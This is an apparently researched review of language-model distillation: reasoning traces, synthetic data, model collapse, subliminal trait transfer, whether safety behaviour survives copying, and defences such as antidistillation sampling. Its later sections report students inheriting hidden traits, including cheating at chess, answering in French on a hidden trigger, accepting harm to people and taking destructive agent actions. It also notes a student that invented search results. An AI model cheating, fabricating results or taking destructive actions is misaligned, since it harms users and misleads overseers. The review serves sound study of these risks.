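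In *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) showed that 1,000 examples could be enough to train a student model. They collected 59,029 questions, obtained a reasoning trace and an answer for each from Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking, and discarded any question that either of two Qwen models could already solve. From the rest they chose 1,000 hard questions across 50 subject areas. Fine-tuning Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on these took 26 minutes on 16 chips and raised its AIME score from 26.7 to 50.0 per cent.

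A change to how the model was run then raised the model's score to 56.7 per cent, compared with the teacher's 60.0 per cent. Whenever the model was about to stop reasoning, the software added the word "Wait", and the model carried on and often corrected itself. Training on all 59,000 examples took 394 chip-hours and gave 53.3 per cent, compared with 50.0 per cent for the chosen thousand under the same conditions. The choice of examples mattered a great deal, since a thousand picked at random gave only 36.7 per cent.

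These studies changed several things at once, so they can't show how much of the gain came from the teacher's working. *DistillGuard* (Jiang, 2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on Qwen3-14B's answers to 10,000 prompts in mathematics, programming and general tasks, then repeated the training with only the final answers, keeping everything else fixed. Without the working, the student's score on MATH-500 fell from 67.8 to 31.4 per cent. Its programming score did not fall, probably because a finished program already contains most of the reasoning behind it. The teacher's long reasoning mode was switched off, so even brief step-by-step solutions helped the student a lot. Some of the fall in the mathematics score may have happened because training on bare answers taught the student to skip steps it could have written itself.

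### Tests further from the lessons

Models distilled from reasoning models come closest to their teachers in contest mathematics. DeepSeek distilled R1 into Qwen2.5-32B, and the scores Muennighoff and colleagues list for the chat version of that model, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, give a rough starting point. On AIME, the distilled student closed about 86 per cent of the gap between that starting point and R1. On GPQA Diamond, which also requires a lot of knowledge of biology, chemistry and physics, it closed about 58 per cent and finished 9.4 points behind R1. The smallest student was weaker still on GPQA Diamond. It scored 33.8 per cent, against 49.9 for GPT-4o and 71.5 for R1, although it beat GPT-4o on AIME.

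In a second experiment, separate from the one whose model narrowly outperformed o1-preview, Huang and colleagues tested whether training on mathematics carries over to other subjects. They selected about 5,000 of their o1 solutions that contained reflection and self-correction, translated them into Chinese with GPT-4o mini, and assembled 10,750 examples in the two languages. They then fine-tuned Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct on these examples, with mixed results. Reuters described this experiment in its review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and official documents.

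Three experts marked the student's answers to 100 general questions before and after the training, giving each answer a score out of 100. The average rose from 81.6 to 88.0 on one half of the questions and from 77.2 to 87.2 on the other. Factual accuracy fell from 10.58 to 10.41 per cent on SimpleQA, a test of obscure facts, and from 69.08 to 62.65 per cent on a set of general questions in Chinese. The student had no internet access but sometimes wrote as if it were using a search engine, and made up the results. Its score for resisting false claims in a question rose slightly, from 89.70 to 92.65 per cent. Its score on one of three safety tests fell from 92.0 to 86.5 per cent.

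The expert ratings rose but factual accuracy did not improve, as with the models trained to imitate ChatGPT in 2023. The answers may have become somewhat more useful, since the questions concerned long-term planning, where a more methodical answer can help. But the ratings don't show how much of the gain came from better presentation. Reuters reported that distillation cannot reproduce a leading model's full capabilities, and the factual scores are consistent with this.

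### Style and skill

In the 2023 experiments, style misled the judges, and automatic marking exposed the problem. *Style over Substance* (Lippmann and Yang, 2025) raised a harder problem, because style improved the marks themselves. Lippmann and Yang identified patterns of structure and wording typical of successful reasoning traces and built a synthetic dataset to reproduce them. Students trained on the synthetic traces performed about as well as students trained on a reasoning model's traces. Performance improved even when Lippmann and Yang altered the synthetic traces to lead to wrong answers. *Antidistillation is Cheap* (Ngo and Chattopadhyay, 2026) summarises the work more strongly, saying that the uniform synthetic data trained students better than a stronger model's complex reasoning did.

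Muennighoff and colleagues had a similar hint in their own data. An automatic grader marked only 53.6 per cent of their 1,000 solutions as correct. They had kept the wrong ones because they wanted the student model to learn the process of reasoning.

If a student model trains on wrong solutions and then solves more new problems, the training was effective by that measure. But the student can't have learned the mathematics from those solutions. It may have learned to write at length, check a step and go back when something looks wrong, habits that help a model use mathematics it already has. If so, the teacher contributes less than the test scores suggest, and a developer could get much of the benefit without a rival's model by writing reasoning traces in the right style.

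*Hán Dān Xué Bú (Mimicry) or Qīng Chū Yú Lán (Mastery)?* compared 14 models and found that teacher models write more on problems that people find harder, with a correlation of 0.64. The distilled students copied the length of the reasoning but lost the link to difficulty. *The Quality-Utility Paradox* found that training a small model on polished answers from a stronger model can leave it worse at mathematics than training on its own answers, apparently because the unfamiliar style is harder to learn.

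The LessWrong forum post *why does off model sft degrade capabilities* traces such damage to the same cause. Training a Qwen model on Llama-8B's outputs lowered its performance, but performance recovered quickly when the model's answers began with a little text from the original Qwen. The model had kept its ability, and the style it learned from Llama had interfered with using it.

### Questions the student may have seen

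A student can also score well on a test because the questions were in its training data. The simplest precaution is to compare the training examples with the test and delete near matches. Muennighoff and colleagues did this by searching for shared runs of eight words, which catches copied questions but will miss reworded or translated ones. Their pool also included AIME exams from 1983 to 2021, so the student had practised that contest's style of question, though not the 2024 problems.

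Deleting matches from the fine-tuning data doesn't affect the student's earlier pre-training, which may have included web pages that discuss the test. DeepSeek's researchers accepted that this was possible despite their efforts to filter the data. They therefore tested R1 on the 2025 AIME, whose problems appeared after its training. It solved 75 per cent of them, against 79.8 per cent of the 2024 problems. The small drop suggests that memorisation explains little of R1's score. The result is weaker evidence that the distilled students hadn't memorised answers, because they began from other companies' base models.

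*The Emperor's New Reasoning*, by Yang, Huang and colleagues, starts from a different warning sign. Small models improved by fine-tuning often do worse when a tester alters the question, so they may have learned only to produce the expected format rather than to reason. A test with altered questions would check for both memorised answers and imitated format.

Many of the headline results also come from tests with very few problems. On a 30-problem test, each problem is worth 3.3 points, and a model with an even chance of solving each one would often score nine points above or below its true level. Muennighoff and colleagues calculated that the true difference between training on 59,000 examples and on the chosen 1,000 could be anywhere from 13 points in favour of the smaller set to 20 points in favour of the larger.

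### Ability the student already had

A thousand examples seem too few to teach a model mathematics. Muennighoff and colleagues hypothesized that the student's pre-training had included large amounts of reasoning, so that fine-tuning "just activates" an ability the model already has. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026), which describes the same model, presents this hypothesis as a finding of the experiment.

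Hu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Can Distillation Work with Limited Resources?*, found a comparable effect with fewer than 920 examples. Their student model did better than both its base model and versions trained by reinforcement learning alone. It also used logical connectives and humanlike phrases much more often than either, and more often tried a second approach and commented on its own progress. These changes in how the model works through a problem are what one would expect if the examples had mainly brought out knowledge it already had.

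Activation alone does not easily explain the results of other student models, though. Muennighoff and colleagues list four 32-billion-parameter models that developers trained on different teachers' reasoning. The last two columns give the percentage of 2024 AIME problems solved.

| Student | Teacher | Examples | Student's score | Teacher's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sky-T1 | QwQ-32B-Preview | 17,000 | 43.3 | 50.0 |
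| s1, without the added "Wait" | Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 1,000 | 50.0 | 60.0 |
| Bespoke-32B | DeepSeek-R1 | 17,000 | 63.3 | 79.8 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | DeepSeek-R1 | 800,000 | 72.6 | 79.8 |

The students' scores rise with their teachers', whereas a teacher's strength should matter little if the examples only brought out an ability the student already had. Comparing R1's two students suggests that more examples helped as well. The comparison across all four models is uncontrolled, since they come from different teams, and a better teacher's traces might just be better at bringing out what the student has. Still, both of R1's students beat their counterparts by more than luck on a couple of problems would explain.

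Telling the two accounts apart requires knowing what the student could have achieved without the teacher. The best estimate comes from DeepSeek's reinforcement-learning run on Qwen2.5-32B, which started from the same kind of base model and scored 25.6 points lower on AIME than the distilled student. That gap doesn't prove the student gained a new ability, since reinforcement learning may leave some existing ability unused. A base model can also pick up reasoning traces from the web before anyone distils it. To guard against this, DeepSeek ran a smaller experiment on Qwen2-Math-7B, which came out in August 2024, a month before o1. With reinforcement learning alone, that model scored 22.3 per cent on the 2024 AIME, against 7.9 per cent for the ordinary instruction-tuned version, so small models can evidently learn some of this reasoning without a teacher.

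### Coding agents

By 2026 researchers were using distillation to train models on longer tasks, in which the model acts as an agent that reads files, runs commands and edits code until a program works. The usual test, SWE-bench, measures how many faults from real software projects the agent can repair. SWE-bench Verified is the standard version, Pro is harder, and Multilingual covers several programming languages.

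*Open-SWE-Traces* (2026) used the most direct method, fine-tuning students on more than 200,000 recorded attempts by MiniMax-M2.5 and Qwen3.5-122B at tasks in nine programming languages. The students scored up to 61.7 per cent on SWE-bench Verified, 57.1 on Multilingual and 36.8 on Pro. The researchers warn that the students probably also inherited their teachers' mistakes and biases.

*SWE-OPD* (2026) used on-policy distillation, in which the teacher scores the student's own attempts. With Qwen3.6-27B as teacher and only 5,000 training tasks, the 9-billion-parameter Qwen3.5-9B reached 61.7 per cent on Verified, 45.2 on Multilingual and 37.9 on Pro. It outperformed a student trained on recordings of the teacher's attempts. That comparison somewhat overstates the method's advantage, because the recordings included attempts in which the teacher had failed or reached the length limit. The researchers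 expect that training only on the successful ones would close part of the gap.

The two projects used different students and teachers, so their nearly equal scores on Verified and Pro are weak evidence of which method is better. Both projects' scores are about 24 points lower on Pro than on Verified. Pro's harder problems would lower any model's score, so the drop alone is not a sign that the students had merely memorised a routine.

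*Agent trajectories as programs* (2026) compared 284 runs by Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a closed frontier model from Anthropic, with 498 by SWE-agent-LM-32B, a student model trained on Claude's recorded work. The student had picked up every type of action that Claude used, but its choices among them were less varied. Its successful runs shared 0.204 of Claude's characteristic tool calls, and its failed runs shared 0.193. The paper treats this as a sign that closer mimicry might raise the success rate. But a difference of 0.011 is very slight support, and it fits just as well with a student that copies Claude's procedure about as much whether or not it understands the fault.

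*Compete Then Collaborate* (2026) tested commercial frontier models as teachers for a student that could already write Python well. The teachers solved a shared set of tasks, and the researchers kept only the solutions that passed hidden tests. Training the student to imitate these solutions either did not help or made it worse. The student improved when the researchers instead used the same material for reinforcement learning, rewarding programs that passed the tests.

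## Synthetic data experiments and the traits that travel with the data

Researchers who trained a student model to code on solutions from several frontier models kept only the solutions that passed hidden tests. Many projects that train on model-written text now use a similar filter as one step in a longer pipeline. Developers collect seed questions, have a model generate answers or more questions, check the results with a verifier, remove near-duplicates and train on what is left.

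### From seed questions to training data

*Self-Instruct* (Wang, Kordi and colleagues, 2022) is an early and influential version. The team wanted to train GPT-3, which had been through little more than pre-training, to follow instructions without paying people to write thousands of examples. They started with a pool of 175 tasks they wrote themselves. In each round, software showed GPT-3 eight tasks from the pool, six written by people and two by GPT-3, and GPT-3 wrote new ones, then an input and an answer for each. The software discarded malformed results and any instruction whose wording overlapped too much with one already in the pool, and added the rest to the pool for the next round. The team then fine-tuned GPT-3 on the resulting 52,445 instructions.

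After the training, GPT-3's score on 119 unseen tasks rose from 6.8 to 39.9. InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model trained with human annotations, scored 40.8. Yet only 54 per cent of the 200 training examples one of the researchers checked were valid in every part, because the filters caught repetition and bad formatting but not wrong answers. Before the training, GPT-3 had usually responded to instructions with irrelevant, repetitive text. The flawed examples probably helped so much because they showed it what a response to an instruction looks like.

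Microsoft's phi models used synthetic data on a larger scale. In *Textbooks Are All You Need* (2023), Gunasekar, Zhang and colleagues trained phi-1, a small programming model, on 6 billion tokens of selected web text and 1 billion tokens of textbooks and exercises written by OpenAI's GPT-3.5. With only 1.3 billion parameters and four days of training on eight chips, it solved 50.6 per cent of HumanEval, a test of short programming problems. For phi-1.5, in *Textbooks Are All You Need II* (2023), the team generated roughly 20 billion more tokens from 20,000 seed topics. The only human-written training text was 6 billion tokens of code. Phi-1.5 matched much larger models on some tests, but *It's All Training* (2026) attributes a weakness to its synthetic text, which was too uniform because it all followed the textbook template. Later phi models brought back selected web pages.

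By 2026 developers were putting much more of the work into checking. Lee and Liang (2026), in *Self-Verified Distillation*, took tens of thousands of mathematics, science and programming questions from a public dataset and discarded the answers that came with them. A Qwen3 model wrote eight solutions to each question and then judged them itself in three stages:

1. The model reads the solution alone and guesses what the question was. It then checks whether the guess matches the original.
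2. It looks for errors of fact or logic.
3. It judges whether the solution is correct.

The model repeated each stage five times, and a single negative verdict eliminated a solution. Lee and Liang then fine-tuned the model on the solutions that passed.

The 4-billion-parameter model's score on the 2026 AIME, a contest held after Qwen3 came out, rose from 59.3 to 69.3 per cent, or three more problems out of thirty, averaged over ten runs. Its score on the science test GPQA Diamond rose from 50.8 to 60.4 per cent, and it gained about four points on each of two programming tests. Without the checks, the model became worse at programming than it had been at the start. Checking only whether each solution was correct gave an average gain of 4.9 points in mathematics, compared with 8.4 for the full procedure. Lee and Liang acknowledge that a model that checks its own work can still approve its systematic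 mistakes. *Statistical Analysis of Synthetic Data with Verification* (2026) cites experiments in which a verified subset of synthetic data beat unverified data by a wide margin, and in some settings beat the full human-written dataset.

NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) describes an industrial pipeline that uses the training questions of many public tests as seeds to generate new questions in the same form, then checks their format, removes duplicates and applies other filters. In a trial with 100 billion tokens of further pre-training, adding these data raised the score on GPQA from 30.8 to 41.9, but the average score in mathematics only from 87.6 to 87.9. The developers excluded the test questions themselves, but practice on questions of the same type may account for some of the GPQA gain.

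### Where synthetic data becomes distillation

In Self-Instruct, GPT-3 generated its own training data. *Principle-Driven Self-Alignment of Language Models from Scratch with Minimal Human Supervision* (2023) notes that Stanford's Alpaca team used the same method. The team, however, used one company's model to generate training data for another company's model. Although the steps were nearly the same, Self-Instruct is self-training and Alpaca is output-based distillation.

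Developers often use the vocabularies of synthetic data and distillation together. *On Data Engineering for Scaling LLM Terminal Capabilities* (2026) presents its method as generating synthetic tasks, but also names a "teacher", DeepSeek-V3.2, chosen for its high score on the relevant test. The filters delete any response containing Chinese characters and any "identity leaks", presumably passages in which the teacher gives its own name.

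An intermediate model can make the origin of synthetic data harder to see. For *It's All Training*, a group led by the French company PleIAs expanded 58,698 Wikipedia articles into SYNTH, a corpus of nearly 80 billion tokens. A model of about 600 million parameters trained on SYNTH scored 11 to 17 points higher than two otherwise identical models trained with the same computing power, one on Wikipedia and the other on educational documents. Two small models generated most of SYNTH's text, and the developers had trained both on the outputs of an unnamed frontier model. A model trained on SYNTH therefore learns indirectly from the frontier model, even though the frontier model did not write most of the corpus.

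Licence terms can also carry over from synthetic data to the models trained on it. *EngGPT2* (2026) describes an open model whose training data included a dataset that NVIDIA generated with Qwen3 and DeepSeek models. Under the dataset's terms, anyone who releases a model trained on it must comply with parts of the Qwen and DeepSeek licences, even if they have never used those models themselves.

### Training on a predecessor's text

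If each generation of models trains on text from the one before, errors may accumulate. Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024), in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, called the result model collapse. They fine-tuned OPT-125m, a small model from Meta, on Wikipedia text, had it generate a dataset of the same size, and fine-tuned the next generation on that dataset alone, repeating this for each generation. Perplexity, a measure of prediction error, rose from 20 to 28. By the ninth generation, the model responded to a prompt about medieval church towers with a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours.

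Sampling alone can cause such a loss, even if each model learns its training data perfectly. Suppose one kind of passage makes up 1 in 10,000 of the original, and each generation trains on 10,000 passages. The chance that a generation sees none of them is

$$\left(1-\tfrac{1}{10{,}000}\right)^{10{,}000} \approx 0.37.$$

Even a perfect learner will never write a kind of passage it hasn't seen, so a kind that is missing from one generation's training text is missing from every later generation. Rare kinds disappear first, and in the long run only one remains. Shumailov and colleagues also ran a version in which each generation trained on a random 10 per cent of the original text as well, and performance fell only slightly.

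Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, argued that it is unrealistic to assume old data are deleted, because human-written text stays on the internet as model-written text accumulates. They trained models of 9 to 125 million parameters from scratch on children's stories. The models' error on test stories rose steadily when each generation's stories replaced the previous ones, but stayed level or fell when the new stories were added to the old. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had generated the "real" stories, so the experiment shows the effect of keeping the starting data, not of keeping human-written text in particular.

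The team's mathematical analysis, for a simple linear model, explains the difference. Fitting a model to a finite, noisy dataset introduces some error. Call that error 1 for the first generation. If each new dataset replaces the last, every generation adds the same amount again, so the error after $n$ generations is about $n$. If the data accumulate, the $i$-th batch is only one part in $i$ of the total. It shifts the fitted model by $1/i$ as much, and the squared error by $1/i^2$:

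$$1+\frac{1}{4}+\frac{1}{9}+\dots+\frac{1}{n^2} < 1.65$$

After ten generations the error is about 10 with replacement and at most about 1.55 with accumulation. The larger amount of data explains only part of this difference. If each generation trains on a dataset as large as the accumulated one but made only of its predecessor's text, the terms shrink as $1/i$ instead, so the total error is about 2.9 after ten generations and keeps growing without limit.

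The two papers tested different procedures and agree where the procedures overlap. Gerstgrasser and colleagues reproduced the damage from replacing the original data, and Shumailov and colleagues found that keeping a little of it prevents most of the damage. Much of the remaining argument is over what counts as collapse. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, reviewed 28 papers and found eight definitions. In one experiment, an image generator's error doubled within five rounds and then levelled off. The researchers who ran it called this collapse because the error had risen, while Gerstgrasser and colleagues called it collapse avoided because the error had stopped rising. Schaeffer and colleagues consider the most dire predictions unrealistic but take the loss of rare cases seriously. Some of them also worked on the accumulation study, so they are not neutral judges of it.

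Later theory suggests that whether models collapse depends on the conditions. *When Models Don't Collapse* (2025) proves that accumulating data avoids collapse under standard statistical assumptions, even as the share of real data shrinks towards zero, but it also constructs cases outside those assumptions in which collapse is arbitrarily fast. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) considers networks of models that train on one another's outputs, and finds that a model collapses only if unstable sources feed into its data. *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) points out that a model that avoids collapse by training on accumulated data can still end up worse than one trained on real data alone.

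Distilling a rival's model once is a single copying step, so this compounding hardly arises. A chain of student models, each trained only on the previous model's answers, would be closer to the replacement experiment.

### Preferences hidden in numbers

Even one copying step can pass on more than the developer asked for. In 2025 Alex Cloud, Minh Le and colleagues reported that a student can pick up a teacher's traits from data unrelated to those traits, which they called subliminal learning. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) describe the procedure in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*. The researchers instruct a teacher to love cats, then ask it to continue lists of three-digit numbers. They delete any reply that contains anything but numbers and separators, and fine-tune a student on about 10,000 of the rest. When they ask the student for its favourite animal, it names cats far more often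 than before.

The effect is strong when the teacher and student share a base model. In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026), a Qwen teacher wrote a million number sequences. After training on them, a student built on the same Qwen model named cats in 57 to 80 per cent of its answers. A Llama student trained on the same numbers named cats in only a few per cent, up from none in 1,000 answers before training. Cloud and colleagues had found that the trait did not pass from GPT-4.1 to a Qwen model. Their mathematical explanation is that if the teacher is a slightly altered copy of the student, training the student on any of the teacher's outputs tends to move its weights in the direction of the alteration. This reasoning does not apply to a student that started from different weights.

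Researchers disagree about whether a teacher and student must share a starting point for traits to transfer. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) argues that they must, and *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) found no transfer of three animal preferences in either direction between Qwen and OLMo models. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026), Tang, Anand and Paulo tested the condition most systematically, using families of small models whose training histories are public. They counted how many students gave the teacher's favourite animal a higher probability than any comparison student did, and measured the size of the increase in those cases.

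| Teacher and student | Students above every comparison student | Median increase in those cases |
|---|---|---|
| Same model (Pythia) | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same initial weights, different order of training data | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different initial weights and different order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Different architectures (Pythia and OLMo) | 14% | 2.5 points |

Traits can therefore transfer between unrelated models, but the effect is usually slight. It may be stronger when the data are ordinary prose, since *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* cites work in which traits passed between model families through natural language.

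The effect is also fragile. Nief and colleagues used LoRA, a common shortcut that trains a small add-on instead of all the weights. With an add-on of the right size, a preference for wolves rose from 8.9 to 50.4 per cent, but to only 12.9 per cent when they removed the standard opening instruction at test time. When they trained all the weights, the effect disappeared. Tang, Anand and Paulo found transfer with full training, though in a much smaller model.

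Cloud and colleagues had mostly studied simple preferences. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026), some of whom belonged to the original team, showed that skills and conditional behaviour can pass from teacher to student too, again with a shared base model. They trained a teacher to count letters, and a student trained on its answers to unrelated questions improved its counting accuracy from 27.3 to 59.8 per cent, against 95.2 for the teacher. Another teacher answered in French whenever a prompt contained a woman's name. Its student, trained only on numbers, answered 23.5 per cent of such prompts in French and none of those with men's names. A third student, trained on numbers from a teacher that cheated at chess, tried to cheat in 58.3 per cent of games, compared with 10.9 per cent without that training. The students always fell short of their teachers, and some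 of these results required the teacher's probabilities, which an outsider normally can't get.

### Whether safeguards survive

Anthropic claims that illicitly distilled models are "unlikely to retain" the safeguards that American companies put in place, and that this makes them a security risk. It published no measurements with the claim. Some safeguards, such as filtering requests and closing suspicious accounts, work outside the model, so a student model can't learn them from text. But a model's trained tendency to refuse dangerous requests is part of its behaviour, so in principle a student can learn it.

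Whether it does may depend partly on the prompts, since a distiller who asks only about programming collects few refusals to learn from. In the experiment closest to the accusation, Huang and colleagues used OpenAI's closed o1 series as the teacher, and their Qwen student lost 5.5 points on one of three safety tests. That is a real loss, but the protections were far from "stripped out entirely", and they came from safety training by Qwen's own developer.

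*Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025) examined student models that DeepSeek had distilled from its own R1. Their decisions to refuse depended on much less of their reasoning than those of GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight OpenAI model. The paper suggests distillation as one possible cause, since a student may learn to imitate the form of deliberation without its function, but the models also differ in many other ways.

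Tang and Yen (2026) provide better-controlled evidence in *Imprinting*. They made two altered versions of Qwen3-32B, one more willing than the original to accept harm to people and one less willing. All the versions answered the same science and mathematics questions, and the researchers kept only correct answers to questions that every version could solve. The data contained no harmful requests or refusals. They then used these answers to train students built on other base models, and tested the students in scenarios where an AI agent must choose between its business objective and avoiding harm to people. The table shows the percentage of scenarios in which each model avoided the harm.

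| Model tested | Harm-accepting teacher | Original teacher | Harm-avoiding teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| The teacher itself | 24.9 | 50.6 | 56.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B student | 31.0 | 45.6 | 58.7 |
| Granite-4.1-8B student | 28.1 | 44.7 | 51.5 |

The students moved towards their teachers' dispositions even though the answers contained nothing about safety. The effect persisted when another model paraphrased the answers. Further safety training on pairs of preferred and rejected answers made the students more careful, but a gap remained between those with the harm-accepting teacher and those with the original one. Ordinary fine-tuning on safety data made all of them much less careful, and they avoided the harm in only 3 to 8 per cent of scenarios. The transfer was weaker with teachers based on a Mistral model, and it almost disappeared in one student.

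Tang and Yen's results are evidence against a general claim that distillation removes safeguards, because a cautious teacher made its students more cautious. But they are weak evidence about refusals. On two standard tests of whether a model complies with harmful requests, the students' scores did not vary consistently by teacher, and the teachers had barely differed on those tests, so there was little difference to pass on.

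Other work finds that safety behaviour can transfer in part. In *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation* (2026), students of an unsafe agent became more likely to take destructive actions when their instructions were ambiguous, but still mostly obeyed explicit prohibitions. Their scores on general tests hardly changed, so a developer who measured only capability would have missed the problem. *SafeSteer* (2026) reports using distillation to teach safety. The teacher refused nearly all of 805 harmless requests, but the student learned the teacher's caution without the excessive refusals.

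The evidence is too thin to settle Anthropic's claim. None of these experiments compared Claude's refusals with those of the models Anthropic accuses of copying it. Even if those models refused less than Claude, comparing the finished models couldn't separate the effect of distillation from that of the safety training their developers added or left out. *Quantifying Subliminal Behavioral Transfer Ratios in Language Model Distillation* (2026) observes that evaluations of distilled models focus on capability and don't check whether safety behaviour carries over. Sokhansanj has proposed that the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation investigate whether distillation transfers safeguards or removes them.

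## Tests of defences and of ways to trace a model's origin

Companies that believe copied models lose their safeguards have a safety reason, as well as a commercial one, to make their answers harder to learn from. A provider can close suspicious accounts, change its answers, or mark them so that it can later recognise a model trained on them. Changing the answers is difficult because a student model learns from the same words that customers pay to read.

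### Hiding the reasoning

When a provider shows a summary instead of the full reasoning trace, the customer still gets the same answer but can no longer check each step. This protects the provider only if the trace stays hidden and a student model learns less without it.

OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation*, published in November 2026, describes an internal test in which automated attackers tried to recover the reasoning behind an earlier answer. They succeeded 54.0 per cent of the time against GPT-6 Astra with its original safeguards and 0.2 per cent of the time against GPT-6.2 Astra with new ones. OpenAI also trained copies of one student model on a teacher model's work, some on the exact traces and others only on what customers see, including summaries of the reasoning.

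OKDIARIO's *OpenAI dice que intentan copiar el razonamiento interno de sus modelos* (2026) reports that students trained on exact traces usually did better after the first round of training than those trained on summaries. After further training, they stayed ahead only at the largest computing budget tested, and the students trained on summaries did better at smaller budgets. OpenAI takes this as support for protecting the traces. The support is modest, since a copier who keeps training seems to lose little by seeing summaries, except when running the student at the largest budget.

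### Rewording, corrupting and shortening answers

Jiang tested nine defences, all of which alter the teacher's answers after it has written them. One removed the teacher's working. Three used a separate model to paraphrase the answers, each at a different strength. Three "poisoned" the answers by replacing 5, 15 or 30 per cent of the correct ones with plausible wrong ones. Two cut answers off at 512 or 1,024 tokens. The table gives the percentage of problems solved under the strongest version of each type. The last two columns show the teacher's own scores, which is the quality that customers would receive.

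| Defence | Student, mathematics | Student, programming | Teacher, mathematics | Teacher, programming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.8 | 91.5 | 78.4 | 98.8 |
| Heaviest paraphrasing | 69.4 | 90.2 | 72.2 | 87.2 |
| 30% wrong answers | 66.6 | 93.9 | 60.0 | 97.6 |
| Cut at 512 tokens | 64.4 | 93.3 | 68.2 | 98.8 |
| Working removed | 31.4 | 93.9 | 12.6 | 91.5 |

Paraphrasing had no statistically significant effect on the student, but it damaged the customers' code. Poisoning lowered the mathematics score by 18 points for customers and by about one point for the student. The student's drop may have been small because students can learn from wrong solutions, as they did in the experiments described earlier. However, the poisoned student's conversation score fell from 8.20 to 7.63 out of 10.

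Removing the working was the only defence that hurt the student badly, and Jiang treats the teacher's fall to 12.6 per cent as the trade-off. That figure is odd, because the defence deletes the working after the teacher has finished, so a correct final answer should survive. Perhaps the deletion often removed the answer too, or the marking software failed to find the answer that was left. If the same fault damaged the training data, the experiment exaggerates both how much hiding the working harms the teacher and how well it protects against distillation.

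Jiang concluded that defences of this kind are generally insufficient. The copier in the experiment sent each prompt only once and trained on whatever came back, so a more capable one would probably do better. However, the teacher and student belonged to the same model family, which may have made copying easier than between, say, Claude and Qwen.

### Changing how the model picks its words

Paraphrasing alters an answer without regard to what a student would learn from it. Savani, Trockman and colleagues (2025), in *Antidistillation Sampling*, instead steer the teacher towards words that should teach a student badly. If $p_T(y)$ is the teacher's probability for the next token $y$, the altered probability is

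$$\tilde p(y) \propto \exp\left(\frac{\log p_T(y)}{\tau} + \lambda\,\hat\Delta(y)\right), \qquad \hat\Delta(y) = \frac{\log p_{\text{worse}}(y) - \log p_{\text{better}}(y)}{2\epsilon}$$

Here $\tau$ is the temperature, $\lambda$ sets the strength of the defence, and $\hat\Delta(y)$ estimates how much training on $y$ would harm a student. The provider can't know which student a copier will use, so it makes the estimate with a small model of its own, the proxy. It keeps two copies of the proxy and shifts their weights by a small amount $\epsilon$, one towards doing worse on a set of problems and the other towards doing better. If the worse copy assigns a token a higher probability than the better copy does, training on that token should make a student worse, so the token gets a bonus.

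Suppose the teacher would produce "so" 60 per cent of the time and "but" 40 per cent, with $\tau = 1$. If the term $\lambda\hat\Delta$ is −0.2 for "so" and +0.2 for "but", the two words become almost equally likely. The teacher might well have produced either word, so the text still reads plausibly, and the small changes add up over a long answer.

In one example, the teacher scored 72 per cent on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, and a student distilled from it in the ordinary way scored 52 per cent. Savani and colleagues then compared two defences that each lowered the teacher's accuracy by 4 per cent. Adding randomness by raising the temperature left the student at about 52 per cent, while antidistillation sampling lowered its score to as little as 40 per cent. Antidistillation sampling also worked when the proxy model and the student came from different model families.

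The loss of quality affects all customers, because the provider alters the sampling for everyone. *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* (Libon, Peetathawatchai and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger loss on GSM8K, a set of school word problems, where the teacher's accuracy fell by about 20 per cent when the student's fell by 40 per cent. Ngo and Chattopadhyay reproduced the method and sometimes found nonsensical tokens in the text. They also call the computation it requires substantial, while Savani and colleagues call it minimal.

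Libon and colleagues objected that such a defence cannot be judged without first specifying what the copier can do. They describe a copier by its query budget (the number of requests it can make), its data budget (the number of different prompts it has), and the API features it can use. Earlier tests had assumed that a copier sends every prompt once and trains on the unprocessed replies.

The team reused the models and the 5,231 prompts from the original GSM8K test but changed the assumptions. They looked at five strengths of the defence, all mild enough for the teacher to keep at least 70 per cent accuracy.

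- Processing on the copier's own machines, without any extra requests, lifted the student above its untrained level at all five strengths. In the original test, the stronger settings had pushed it below that level.
- A query budget of twice the number of prompts almost fully restored the student at the three mildest strengths.
- One further input option, which some commercial APIs offer and others have removed, added about five points. With larger query budgets, the student then recovered almost completely at all five.

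A provider can't limit requests too tightly, because honest customers also receive the degraded answers and will ask again when one is wrong. Libon and colleagues gave the copier only as many requests as such a customer would need, and at the stronger settings that was enough for near-complete recovery. The more the defence harms ordinary users, the more repeat requests the provider has to allow.

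The experiment tested one defence against one small student model, using school mathematics and a fixed amount of data, so it doesn't prove that other defences fail. But it means that a provider or regulator who relies on a published figure for a defence also relies on the assumptions made about the copier.

### Changing the style

Lippmann and Yang found that students gain a good deal from style alone, so Ngo and Chattopadhyay tried to spoil the teacher's style while keeping its answers correct. They recorded the teacher's internal activations as it wrote ordinary answers and answers in a chosen style, then averaged the difference. Adding that difference to the activations during later answers pushes the teacher into the chosen style. They used four styles: a rambling scratchpad, dense jargon, a digression into an irrelevant problem, and a false start that the model then corrects.

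The teacher was Google's Gemma 3 12B. With all four styles mixed, the scores of three of the four students fell by 9 to 12 per cent on the two mathematics tests, except that Llama 3.1 8B's fell by 5.7 per cent on the harder one. The scores of the strongest student, Qwen3-8B, fell by 6 to 7 per cent. The digressions alone lowered one student's score on GSM8K by up to 32 per cent. The effect was much smaller on multiple-choice tests.

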